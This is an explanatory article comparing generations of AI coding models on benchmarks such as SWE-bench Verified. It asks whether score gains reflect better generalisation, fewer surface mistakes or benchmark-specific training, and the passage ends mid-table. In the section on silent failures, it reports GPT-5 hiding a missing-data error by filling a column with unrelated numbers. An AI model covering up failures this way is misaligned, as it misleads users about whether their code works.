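# Do newer AI models generalise better at coding, or do they make fewer surface mistakes?

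## What would count as better generalisation in a coding model?

Researchers compare AI coding models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with automated tests that check whether each answer works. Scores tend to rise with each model generation, or new version from the same developer. For instance, Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, publishes a leaderboard for *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of 500 repair tasks from real Python projects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.4% of them, Opus 4.6 78.2%, Opus 4.7 82.0%, Opus 4.8 88.6% and Opus 5 97.0%. By September 2026, Vals AI had stopped running new releases on the benchmark because the scores had saturated.

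Opus 5 solves a net 103 more tasks than Opus 4.5, but the total doesn't show what changed. Opus 5 may be better at problems unlike those it has seen before. It may understand programming about as well as Opus 4.5 but mistype fewer names. Or it may have become better specifically at these 500 tasks, which come from public projects whose fixes anyone can download.

### From a task to a score

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python tasks. The model receives the first line of a function and a short description of what it should do, then writes the rest. An average of 7.7 tests per task run the function on chosen inputs and check the results.

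One of the tasks is to add up the odd numbers that stand at even positions in a list. Python counts positions from zero, so for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 5 + 7 = 12. A correct solution might look like this:

```python
def solution(lst):
    total = 0
    for position, value in enumerate(lst):
        if position % 2 == 0 and value % 2 == 1:
            total += value
    return total
```

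Chen and colleagues scored programs by running tests, because a programmer could write the same function in dozens of other ways. The older method measured how closely an answer's text resembled a reference solution, the human-written program that a benchmark treats as correct. In their data, wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did. Their model, Codex, got the odd-numbers task right in about 17% of its attempts. Because results vary between attempts, papers usually report pass@1, the chance that one attempt passes, and sometimes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts does.

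*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on repairing existing codebases, using tasks from GitHub, where many programmers share code. The model gets an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix. These codebases average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The model returns a patch, which is a list of lines to change.

One example comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, with an error message that the variable `kern` was used before it had a value. The grading software applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests, all of which must pass. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it. In this case, it checks that `kernS` now turns that text into the right expression. The second group passed both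 before and after the fix, and is there to catch a patch that breaks something else. These are called hidden tests because the model sees none of them. Visible tests are those the model can see or run while it works.

Models now attempt such repairs as agents, working in steps with tools to search files, edit them and run commands. The software that supplies the tools and runs the model is called the harness, and it accounts for part of any score. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a report for the research group Epoch AI, cites a case in which a custom harness alone raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. Vals AI gives every model the same minimal harness with a single command-line tool, so the Opus scores above are at least comparable in that respect.

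### How SWE-bench Verified came about, and how small its tasks are

Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

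Some of these tasks were nearly impossible. In one, the hidden test required a warning message whose exact wording appeared nowhere in the issue. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that OpenAI had 93 professional developers review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI used the harshest of the three ratings. The reviews flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid fix. After counting other faults as well, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks. It then selected 500 from the remainder, keeping as many as it could of those that would take a developer more than an hour and choosing the rest at random.

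Still, few long tasks remained. The developers had estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who knew the codebase. By Brand and Denain's count, 39% of the tasks were rated at under 15 minutes, 52% at between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three tasks at over four hours. The human fixes changed 5 lines on average in the quickest group and 14 in the next. The estimates look too low, since engineers who tried four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks for the evaluation group METR needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Nearly half of all the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. A model that fixed everything rated at under an hour and nothing else would score 91%, so most of the score reflects small repairs in well-known Python code.

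Test results are also an imperfect measure of whether a fix is correct. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 243 failed attempts by three leading models of late 2025 and found that the tests had rejected a plausible fix in 40 of them. In one Django task that involved passing options to a Python process, Gemini 3 Pro passed the flag and its value as two items, while the human fix joined them into one. Python accepts both forms, but the test accepted only the joined form. A later audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), found so many faulty tests and leaked answers that the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

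### Three ways for code to fail

A surface mistake is a local error that stops code from building or running, such as a syntax error, a missing import, a wrong name or a type mismatch. In the odd-numbers function, it could be one missing letter in the last line.

```python
    return totl    # the variable is called total
```

Python halts here with an error whatever the list contains. Mistakes of this kind are not confined to weak programmers or tiny models. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, collected 86,726 programs that had failed to compile or had crashed, written by seven models in four languages, and every model had produced plenty of undeclared variables, missing imports and simple type mismatches. (The models were mostly small or from early 2025 and before, GPT-4.1-mini among them.)

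A logic error leaves code that runs but does the wrong thing, because the method or the reading of the requirement is wrong. Suppose the model counts positions from one:

```python
    for position, value in enumerate(lst, start=1):
```

For the input 5, 8, 7, 1, the function runs without crashing but returns 1 instead of 12, so only a test that checks for the correct output will catch the error.

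Surface mistakes and faults of reasoning are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Nogueira and colleagues left Python out of their study partly because a C compiler rejects an undeclared variable at once, while in Python the error shows up only when the faulty line runs. *PyMETA* (2026), a dataset of student programs, classifies an error as explicit if it prevents the program from finishing and as a logic error if it appears only in failed tests. That rule is easy to automate, but it records symptoms rather than causes. The SymPy bug, for example, was a variable used before it had a value. That sounds like a typing slip, but one path through the function never set the variable, and whoever repairs it has to work out what should happen on that path. A count of error messages will therefore include some faults of reasoning as surface mistakes.

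Then there is code that works on the cases in view and nowhere else. The description of the odd-numbers task includes three worked examples, and this function gets all three right:

```python
def solution(lst):
    answers = {(5, 8, 7, 1): 12, (3, 3, 3, 3, 3): 9, (30, 13, 24, 321): 0}
    return answers.get(tuple(lst), 0)
```

The program returns 0 when given a list holding only the number 1. Strictly speaking, this is also a logic error, but of a special sort, because the program handles the given examples correctly and fails to generalise beyond them.

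### Four levels of generalisation

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), an essay on how to evaluate AI, loosely defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations "that differ from previously encountered situations". For coding, that means success on inputs, tasks, codebases or languages that differ from those the model was trained on or shown. How much they differ matters, so it helps to separate four levels.

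The lowest level is handling new inputs to the same program, which the lookup table above fails to do. The usual measure is the visible-hidden gap, which is a program's pass rate on visible tests minus its pass rate on hidden tests. Strictly speaking, this kind of generalisation is a property of the program, but a model that keeps writing programs that fail on new inputs has a problem too.

The next level is solving changed versions of a known task. When asked for the even numbers at odd positions, for example, a model that has only memorised the answer to the familiar task will give that answer. The level above that is solving new tasks, for which the model has no similar answer memorised.

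The highest level of generalisation is working in unfamiliar codebases and languages, where habits that were correct elsewhere can cause errors. In Python, the check `value % 2 == 1` finds every odd number, including negative ones. In Java, the remainder of -3 divided by 2 is -1, so the same check misses negative odd numbers. A model that translated its Python line by line would write Java that compiles and runs but gives wrong results. SWE-bench contains only Python tasks, but the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists a growing number of successors that add Java and other languages, visual bugs and longer tasks.

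*On the Measure of Intelligence* distinguishes tasks that are new only to a system from tasks that are also new to its developers. Developers can prepare a system for tasks they know about, and this applies to every public benchmark. A model that has never seen a particular SWE-bench task may still solve it because its developers trained it on thousands of similar ones.

### What each explanation predicts

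The three explanations of a higher score are better generalisation, fewer surface mistakes, and a benchmark-specific gain, which is a rise in one benchmark's score that does not carry over to comparable tasks outside it. Each explanation implies a different set of other changes between an older model and a newer one.

| What to look at | Better generalisation | Fewer surface mistakes | Benchmark-specific gain |
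|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable tasks outside the benchmark | Score rises | Score rises | Score hardly moves |
| Failures that disappear | Mostly logic errors | Mostly crashes and failed builds | Either kind, but only on the benchmark |
| Older model with extra attempts or error messages to work from | Stays well behind | Recovers much of the difference | Stays behind on the benchmark, level elsewhere |

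Arguments about this subject tend to go wrong on the first row. A model that makes fewer typing slips makes fewer everywhere, including on private code in a language it rarely encounters. A gain that carries over to new tasks therefore rules out a purely benchmark-specific explanation, but it does not show that the model reasons better about unfamiliar problems. Showing that requires checking which failures went away.

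Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems, solutions or tests in a model's training data, is the best-known source of benchmark-specific gains, but not the only one. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) separates exposure to a benchmark's own data from exposure to the same type of task, which is broader. For example, heavy training on Django bug reports could raise a model's SWE-bench score even if no answers had leaked. Whether that counts as cheating is a matter of taste, since the training does make the model better at Django, but the higher score is little evidence that the model would do better on a bank's private codebase.

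All three explanations can be true at once, and probably are to some degree for any real pair of models. Their contributions to the difference in score don't simply add up. If a patch contains both a misspelled name and a wrong method, fixing only one doesn't change the score, because the task still fails.

### The transfer gap

The simplest way to measure how well a model's coding ability carries over is the transfer gap, which is its score on a familiar benchmark minus its score on comparable tasks that are changed or new.

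| | Familiar tasks | Changed tasks | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| New model | 80 | 66 | 14 |
| Gain | 20 | 16 | |

The new model gained 20 points on the familiar tasks and 16 on the changed ones, so four fifths of the improvement carried over. The gap between the two sets of tasks widened from 10 points to 14, which could fairly be described as greater dependence on familiar material, but the improvement that carried over matters more to anyone deciding whether to upgrade. The wider gap is also less of a concern because both models lose nearly the same proportion of their score when the tasks change, 17% for the old model and 17.5% for the new one.

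A gap in a single model is hard to interpret, because the changed tasks may just be harder. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, where they rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. To interpret the drop, they compared many models. Each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new one, whereas gains should have shrunk on the new set if a decade of tuning had fitted later models to the old photographs. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. The corresponding figure for the invented pair above is 0.8, which would suggest that some of the gain is specific to the familiar tasks, provided the difference is larger than chance would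 produce.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models' scores on a well-known set of school problems with their scores on newly written problems of the same kind. Some models scored as much as 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models at the time showed little or no drop.

The definition depends heavily on which tasks count as comparable. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 84 tasks inside the editor of the game platform Roblox. From Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8, the score rose by 6.0 points, close to the 6.6-point rise that Vals AI recorded on SWE-bench Verified. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose by 1.2 points, compared with 13.6 on SWE-bench Verified. However, the Roblox tasks use a different language and different tools, and have a five-minute limit. Any of these could hold a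 model back for reasons unrelated to familiarity, so the scores alone can't show that the first gain was general and the second benchmark-specific. A cleaner test would change the familiar tasks and follow one model family through its versions. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of memorisation in code models, still listed such a test as future work in April 2026.

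## Which mistakes have newer models stopped making?

A common view is that newer coding models have mostly stopped making surface mistakes and now fail on logic. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest support for this view in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, a review of 126 studies whose updated version covers work up to June 2026. They tracked OpenAI's GPT models from GPT-2 to GPT-4o and concluded that low-level bugs decrease as models get stronger, while errors of logic and meaning become more prominent.

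The evidence for that trend is weaker than the number of studies, 126, suggests. It covers only one developer's models and stops at GPT-4o, from 2024. The review's figures of 83% for functional bugs and 48% for syntax bugs are the shares of studies that mention each kind, so a study that found one missing bracket counts as much as a study that found thousands. Gao and colleagues also warn that researchers examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 far more often than GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that the more people look at a model, the more kinds of bug they find. This is probably why the variety of reported bugs grew as the models improved.

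Better counting would fix some of this, but not a problem with the usual way of comparing models, which is to sort each model's failures by type and see which type has the largest share.

### Why the share of logic errors rises by itself

Suppose that 30% of an old model's programs fail to run because of surface mistakes. Two in five of the programs that do run give a wrong answer, so 42% of all attempts pass. A new model cuts surface mistakes to 5% but reasons only as well as the old one, so two in five of its running programs still give a wrong answer. Its pass rate rises to 57% because more of its programs run.

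| Per 100 attempts | Surface mistakes | Logic errors | Passes | Logic errors as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 | 28 | 42 | 48% |
| Fewer surface mistakes only | 5 | 38 | 57 | 88% |
| Half the rate of logic errors only | 30 | 14 | 56 | 32% |
| Both improvements | 5 | 19 | 76 | 79% |

With fewer surface mistakes, logic errors rise from 48% to 88% of all failures. Their number also rises, from 28 to 38, because programs that used to crash now run long enough to give a wrong answer. The new model's logic has not changed, but sorting the two models' failures by type would make it look worse.

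The model in the third row makes as many surface mistakes as the old one, but only 20% of its running programs have logic errors, down from 40%. It scores 56%, almost the same as the 57% in the second row, yet logic errors make up only 32% of its failures. A model with both improvements scores 76%. That gain of 34 points is larger than the 29 points from adding the separate gains of 15 and 14.

The failure rate among programs that run is more informative. It is 40% in the first two rows and 20% in the last two, which exactly matches the change in logic errors.

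A program with a misspelled name is probably more likely than others to contain a logic error too, since a hard task makes both more likely. The figures above assume that the two kinds of error are independent. Suppose instead that 60% of the 25 rescued programs have a logic error, rather than 40%. The new model's score is then 52% rather than 57%, and 45% of its running programs fail. It looks worse at logic than the old model, even though the only change is that it has stopped misspelling names.

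There is some evidence that real errors cluster in this way. Nogueira and colleagues collected 86,726 broken programs and recorded what happened when models saw the error message and tried again. The models removed a missing-import error about 80% of the time, but only 12% of the programs went on to pass every test, so roughly 15% of the programs with a repaired import were correct. The same models' ordinary first attempts passed at least 24% of the time, even for the weakest model in the hardest language. The comparison is rough, because some of the repaired programs may have had a second compilation error rather than a logic error, but it suggests that removing a surface mistake helps less than it would if errors were independent.

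### Separating the two in real results

The failure rate among running programs is easy to compute if a benchmark reports how each attempt ended. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, did this for six models on 1,651 programming-contest problems in five languages. Each model wrote five solutions per problem and language, without access to a compiler. These are some of the results for C++, in per cent of attempts (rounding keeps one row from adding up to 100):

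| | Fails to compile | Crashes | Wrong answer or too slow | Passes | Passes, among programs that compile and don't crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 26 | 3 | 37 | 35 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 11 | 2 | 45 | 42 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3 | 1 | 28 | 68 | 71 |

Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder are both made by Alibaba and are the same size, but the Coder version had extra training on code. Its pass rate is 7 percentage points higher. The whole gain comes from more of its programs compiling, because once a program runs, the two models are equally likely to be right (last column). The Coder version also gives more wrong or slow answers (45%, up from 37%) because more of its programs run, so the increase doesn't mean it is worse at logic.

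The pattern is the same in the other languages. The Coder version's lead ranges from 6 points in Python to 10 in Rust, but among programs that run, the two models are always less than three points apart. If repaired programs tend to be the harder ones, as the error-message data suggest, the steady 48% may hide a small improvement in logic, but it can't hide a large one.

By contrast, most of GPT-4.1-mini's lead must come from what the programs do once they run. If all of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs had compiled and run, and had been correct as often as those that did, it would have scored 48%, still 20 points behind. None of the pairs compared here are successive generations, but the comparison shows that both kinds of gain occur in practice and that ordinary results are enough to tell them apart.

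*ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets 224 tasks on the server side of web applications, and an agent passes only if its service starts and answers requests correctly. Yang and colleagues sorted the failures of three models by type. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had 76 failures from missing file paths, against 19 for GPT-5. Logic errors were prominent among the failures of GPT-5 (30 cases) and of the large Qwen3-Coder-480B (49). Yang and colleagues took this to mean that as models improve, their failures shift towards errors in reasoning.

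Newer models may well have stopped making some kinds of mistakes, but we can't tell which from these error counts. Qwen3-8B solved 8% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 49%. On the 92 tasks where the agent also had to set up the environment, Qwen3-8B got fewer than one in five services to start, so its logic was rarely tested. The two models also differ in size and aren't an older and a newer version of the same model.

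The more useful result from *ABC-Bench* concerns those same 92 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the service running in about 78% of them, and about 80% of the running services then passed the functional tests. GPT-5 got fewer than half running, but over 80% of those passed. The two models look about equally good at writing the application itself, with Sonnet's advantage lying in the setup. (The services GPT-5 managed to start may have been the easier ones, which would flatter it.)

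### Which models still make basic mistakes

Both studies by Nogueira and colleagues appeared in the summer of 2026 and conclude that models still fail in basic and avoidable ways. They are weaker evidence against the supposed trend than their dates suggest. *PROBE* tested GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four small open models, all from early 2025 or before. The study of 86,726 errors uses the same problems and programs, so it isn't independent confirmation, though it adds one newer model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-120b.

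In the newest model's C++ code, Nogueira and colleagues found one missing import, against 198 for GPT-4.1-mini, 532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1,331 for Qwen2.5 14B. It made 102 compilation errors of all kinds, compared with 347 for GPT-4.1-mini and 2,486 for Qwen2.5 14B. Its Java code also crashed less often, with 132 runtime errors, while the other six models each had between 345 and 924. Most of those crashes come from mistakes like reading past the end of a list, which take some thought to avoid. So the newest model had largely stopped leaving out imports, the best-known surface mistake, and it also made fewer deeper errors.

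GPT-oss-120b had 30 type mismatches among its C++ compilation errors, while the four small models each had between 198 and 569. Percentages would again have given a different impression, because those 30 made up 29% of its C++ compilation errors, the highest share of any model.

Missing imports are an imperfect sign of ability, because they seem to be partly a matter of habit. Gemini 2.0 Flash omitted imports in C++ about as often as the much weaker DeepSeek-Coder-V2, but left only three variables undeclared, compared with DeepSeek's 95. A model that declares its variables so reliably can presumably also write the `#include` lines that C++ needs. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that some models may have trained on contest solutions from websites that add these lines automatically.

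Prompting also affects which mistakes models make. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step before writing code, missing imports in C++ fell from about 3,800 to about 2,400. Other compilation errors rose by nearly 600 because the models wrote more elaborate programs. Runtime errors in Java hardly changed, going from 4,051 to 4,090. Many newer models reason before answering by default. On this evidence, that alone could prevent many missing imports, even if the models knew no more about programming.

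Surface mistakes don't always become less common with each new release. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025), a tool for checking whether a new model writes worse Python than the one it replaces, found that GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo at handling missing imports, though both models are now outdated.

### Syntax errors in program proofs

The most striking fall in surface mistakes is in Dafny, an unusual programming language in which the programmer writes the code and also states what it is supposed to do. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the code does it. The programmer usually has to help by adding annotations such as loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a loop repeats, and sometimes intermediate steps of the proof.

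*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) removed these annotations from 110 working Dafny programs and asked models to put them back. Syntax errors appeared in 27% of attempts by the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 1% of attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The paper counts wrong types and unknown names as syntax errors, so the category corresponds closely to surface mistakes.

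The two models come from different companies, and they were writing annotations rather than whole programs. The percentages also pool every attempt, including up to nine rounds of repair on each program. A model that keeps failing on the same program contributes more attempts, which may exaggerate GPT-4's figure. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, when there was presumably less Dafny code to learn from. Even so, the drop from 27% to 1% is too large for these factors to explain entirely.

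The study also shows that fewer syntax errors account for little of the overall improvement. GPT-4 solved 20% of the programs at its first attempt, and Opus 4.5 solved 46%. Without syntax errors, GPT-4 would have solved about 27%, assuming the repaired attempts succeeded as often as its other attempts.

Error messages helped the two models very differently.

| Programs solved | GPT-4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
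|---|---|---|
| Five separate attempts | 29% | 52% |
| Five attempts, with the verifier's errors after each failure | 31% | 90% |
| Ten attempts, with the verifier's errors after each failure | 35% | 96% |

Even with ten attempts and the verifier's help, GPT-4 solved fewer programs than Opus 4.5 did on its first try. Error messages are most useful for surface mistakes, since they often name the line and the problem, so GPT-4 should have come close to Opus 4.5 if surface mistakes had been its main difficulty. Newer models have also become much better at using error messages, which a count of syntax errors would not measure.

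The proof remains the hard part. Across all models and settings, Faria and colleagues estimated that each additional line of proof help a program needed cut the odds of success by about 44%, while each additional line of ordinary code cut them by about 7%. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 working together failed on only two programs, whose human solutions needed four and ten auxiliary theorems.

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7

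Comparisons of successive versions of one model are harder to find, but *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its study of 13 models. In each task, the agent receives the old version of an open-source project and must build the new version's features. The 115 upgrades cover five languages, with a median of about 3,700 changed lines in 51 files. Each task has around five subtasks with their own hidden tests.

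Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then read the test output for 3,603 failed subtasks and assigned each a cause. In a sample of 50 that people also labelled, its labels matched theirs 88% of the time. Build errors are mostly surface mistakes, and so are interface mismatches, where the code exists but has the wrong name, parameters or location. An implementation error is code that builds but behaves wrongly. The other categories are features the agent never wrote and runs where it gave up or ran out of budget.

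| Failed subtasks | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build errors | 25 | 5 | 80 | 89 |
| Interface mismatches | 12 | 3 | 22 | 12 |
| Implementation errors | 94 | 75 | 132 | 102 |
| Missing features | 26 | 40 | 69 | 63 |
| Agent gave up or ran out | 5 | 13 | 9 | 16 |
| Total | 162 | 136 | 312 | 282 |

Opus 4.7 made far fewer surface mistakes than Opus 4.6, with build errors and interface mismatches together falling from 37 to 8. Implementation errors, which are mistakes in logic, fell by a fifth. But Opus 4.7 left work unfinished more often, with missing features and abandoned runs together rising from 31 to 53.

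Features that were never written can't contain logic errors, so this comparison covers only subtasks with complete code that could be tested. The published pass rates imply that about 25% of these subtasks did not behave correctly for Opus 4.6, compared with about 19% for Opus 4.7, so the newer model still shows an improvement in logic.

By contrast, the Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made no fewer build errors in K2.6 than in K2.5, but their implementation errors dropped from 132 to 102. By the same rough calculation, the failure rate of code that could be tested fell from 41% to 30%. Models don't always seem to learn to write code that builds before they learn to write code that works.

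As in the invented example, shares of failures are misleading when comparing the strongest and weakest models in the study. Opus 4.7 made 75 implementation errors, while ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, which came last, made 82 in far less working code. These errors are 55% of Opus 4.7's failures and only 17% of Seed-2.0-Pro's, but only because Seed-2.0-Pro had so many other failures.

The Opus comparison is based on one run of each task per model. Opus 4.7 completed 45 of the 115 tasks and Opus 4.6 completed 37. That difference could be luck, although a second harness gave almost the same gap. Opus 4.7 also ran at a higher reasoning setting than Opus 4.6, which used its default. The setting may have mattered little, because both models averaged about 140 steps and wrote almost the same amount of text.

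A bigger problem is that one mistake can cause several failures. Errors elsewhere caused nearly half of Opus 4.6's 25 build errors. In one of GPT-5.4's runs, a single faulty import line stopped a Python package from loading, and all five subtasks failed. The fall from 25 to 5 may therefore reflect only a few separate mistakes.

The classification also covers only 1,065 of the roughly 1,220 attempts that left a task incomplete. Coverage looks similar for the two Opus models, since their classified failure counts are in the same proportion as their failure rates, but it seems to differ among some other models. For example, Qwen3.6-Plus has more classified failures than Qwen3.5-397B despite a higher pass rate, so the raw counts are a poor basis for comparing those two.

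### Slips that run, and agents that never start

Even a fall in implementation errors doesn't prove better reasoning. In one *RoadmapBench* example, Kimi K2.5 wrote a function to measure how unequal the numbers in each row of a table are. For a row with three zeros and one large number, the answer should be 1. The function returned 0.25 because the model divided by `n - 1` in the last step instead of multiplying by `n / (n - 1)`. The rest of the method was right, and six of the seven tests passed.

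This is a logic error by the usual definitions, but it is much closer to a typing slip than to a failure to understand the problem. Errors of this general kind, such as wrong formulas and wrong conditions, account for 23% of all the failures that Xu and colleagues classified, while misunderstandings of the specification account for only 6%. The first group must include some real faults of reasoning, but the categories don't show how many. If newer models make fewer logic errors, part of the reason may be that they make fewer slips in code that older models could already write.

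An error that takes deeper understanding to explain can also be mistaken for a surface mistake, as with the SymPy bug. GPT-5.4's faulty import counts as a build error and needs only a one-line fix, but a programmer has to work out the order in which Python loads the parts of the package to see why the line was wrong.

Agents also fail in a way that fits neither category. Xu and colleagues describe a run in which Opus 4.6 had to write seven features for a database library. It spent all 249 of its steps rearranging folders, repeating the same command to count files towards the end, and wrote none of the features. GPT-5.4 had a milder form of the problem. Missing features were its most common failure, at 36%, and in another 9% of cases it explored the code at length and then stopped without writing a solution.

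These categories are a little loose. All seven subtasks failed in the run with the folders, but the published count for Opus 4.6 lists only five failures from unfinished work. The rise from 5 to 13 between the two Opus versions is therefore weak evidence that the newer one leaves work unfinished more often. It is better evidence that sorting failures on long tasks into surface mistakes and logic errors leaves out a good deal, since unfinished work made up 39% of Opus 4.7's failures.

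A low error count in an agent study can come from better checking as well as from better writing. The models in *PROBE* wrote their programs in one go, so every mistake counted. The agents in *RoadmapBench* could compile their code, read the errors and fix them before submitting it. Opus 4.7's five build errors are the ones left in the submitted code, and it may have made and fixed many more. The difference hardly matters to someone who uses the finished code.

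### Do crashes turn into silent failures?

Some programmers see the decline in crashes as bad news. Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds risk models for lenders, argued in *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026) that older models tended to fail with an error the programmer could see and fix. He said newer models more often produce code that runs and appears to work, sometimes because the model has removed a safety check or invented plausible data. Such a failure can go unnoticed until it does damage much later.

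Twiss tested the idea with a short Python program that loads a table and tries to add 1 to a column called `index_value`. The program crashes because the table has no such column. He gave the error to several versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for corrected code without commentary. No correct fix exists, because the data are missing.

GPT-4 responded usefully in nearly every trial, for instance by explaining that the column was probably missing or by adding code that reported the problem. GPT-4.1 usually printed the names of the columns that did exist. GPT-5 made the error disappear every time by adding 1 to the row numbers, which filled the new column with figures unrelated to the request. Twiss suspects that developers train models on whether users accept the code, which rewards any code that runs.

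With ten trials per model, the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on this question is too consistent to be chance. But repeating one question shows only how reliably each model responds to that prompt, not how often the same thing happens in other work. The instruction to return only code also affected the result. In three trials GPT-4 gave its warning by ignoring that instruction, so a model that follows instructions more strictly has less room to be helpful. This doesn't fully explain GPT-5's result, since GPT-4.1 flagged the problem inside the code.

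Examples of silent failures are not enough to support the wider claim that they are replacing crashes. The invented figures showed that silent failures can rise from 28 to 38 per hundred attempts just because more programs run, and the Qwen models in *PROBE* show the same effect with real programs. A user may therefore be right that more wrong answers look fine, but the model has not necessarily become more inclined to hide its errors.

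Where successive versions of the same model can be compared, the evidence doesn't show that crashes have merely turned into silent failures. That would have raised the number of implementation errors, but from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 these fell by 19, while build errors fell by 20. However, *RoadmapBench* gives its agents tasks that can be done, and Twiss's complaint is about what a model does when a task can't be done. A proper test of that would give successive versions a large and varied set of impossible requests, allow them to say that a request is impossible, and count how often each version makes something up.

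## Do newer models solve new problems, or old ones more reliably?

Sorting failures by type doesn't account for the fact that a model that fails a task may pass it on another try. A newer model can therefore score higher either by solving tasks the older model never solved or by consistently solving tasks the older model solved only occasionally. Researchers distinguish between the two by running each model many times on the same tasks.

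### What repeated attempts reveal

The usual summary is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them pass, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures.

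If a model passes 2 of 10 attempts, its pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 0.20. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. Treating the pass rate as exactly 0.2 and computing 1 − 0.8⁵ gives 0.67. This method gives estimates that are too low on average because it is equivalent to putting each attempt back after drawing it, so the same failure can appear twice in a group.

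A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks. Here are three invented models on 100 tasks. The old model always solves 40 of them, solves each of another 40 a quarter of the time, and never solves the last 20.

| | 40 easy tasks | 40 uncertain tasks | 20 hardest tasks | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | Always | 25% of the time | Never | 50% | 80% |
| More reliable model | Always | 75% of the time | Never | 70% | 80% |
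| Model with wider reach | Always | 25% of the time | Always | 70% | 100% |

Both newer models score 70% on a single attempt, and only pass@100 shows that one of them solves no new problems. When a new generation raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged at large k, it has become more reliable on problems that earlier models could already solve given enough attempts.

Greater reliability doesn't necessarily mean fewer surface mistakes. A model that solves a task a quarter of the time may fail the other attempts because it misspells names or because it keeps choosing the wrong method. Whether a model seems never to solve a task also depends on how many attempts it gets, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually fail all of the first hundred.

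Published comparisons of successive coding models seldom allow many attempts at each problem (large k). In the Dafny study by Faria and colleagues, GPT-4 with several attempts still trailed Claude Opus 4.5 with one, so luck on a single attempt doesn't explain the difference. But we can't tell from so few attempts what GPT-4 could solve with five hundred.

### Does reinforcement learning add new ability?

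Much of the recent progress in coding models comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, software checks each answer, and training makes answers like those that passed more likely. If no attempt at a problem ever passes, training has no success to reinforce, so it might only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. But habits strengthened on easier problems might also combine to solve harder ones. Researchers disagree about which happens in practice.

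In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For code, one pair was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a version of it trained on 12,000 programming problems. The other was a 14-billion-parameter model and DeepCoder, which other researchers had built from it. In both pairs, the trained model solved more problems when given one attempt or a few, but the starting model overtook it as the number of attempts grew.

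Yue and colleagues also list which of about 50 consecutive problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, each Qwen model solved at least once. The starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including 19 that both solved, so the trained model gained one problem and lost four. This is weak evidence that training destroys ability, because a model that solves a problem very rarely can fail every attempt by chance, but it is better evidence that training added little.

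The clearest numbers come from mathematics, where Yue and colleagues followed one model through its training and tested it on 821 problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
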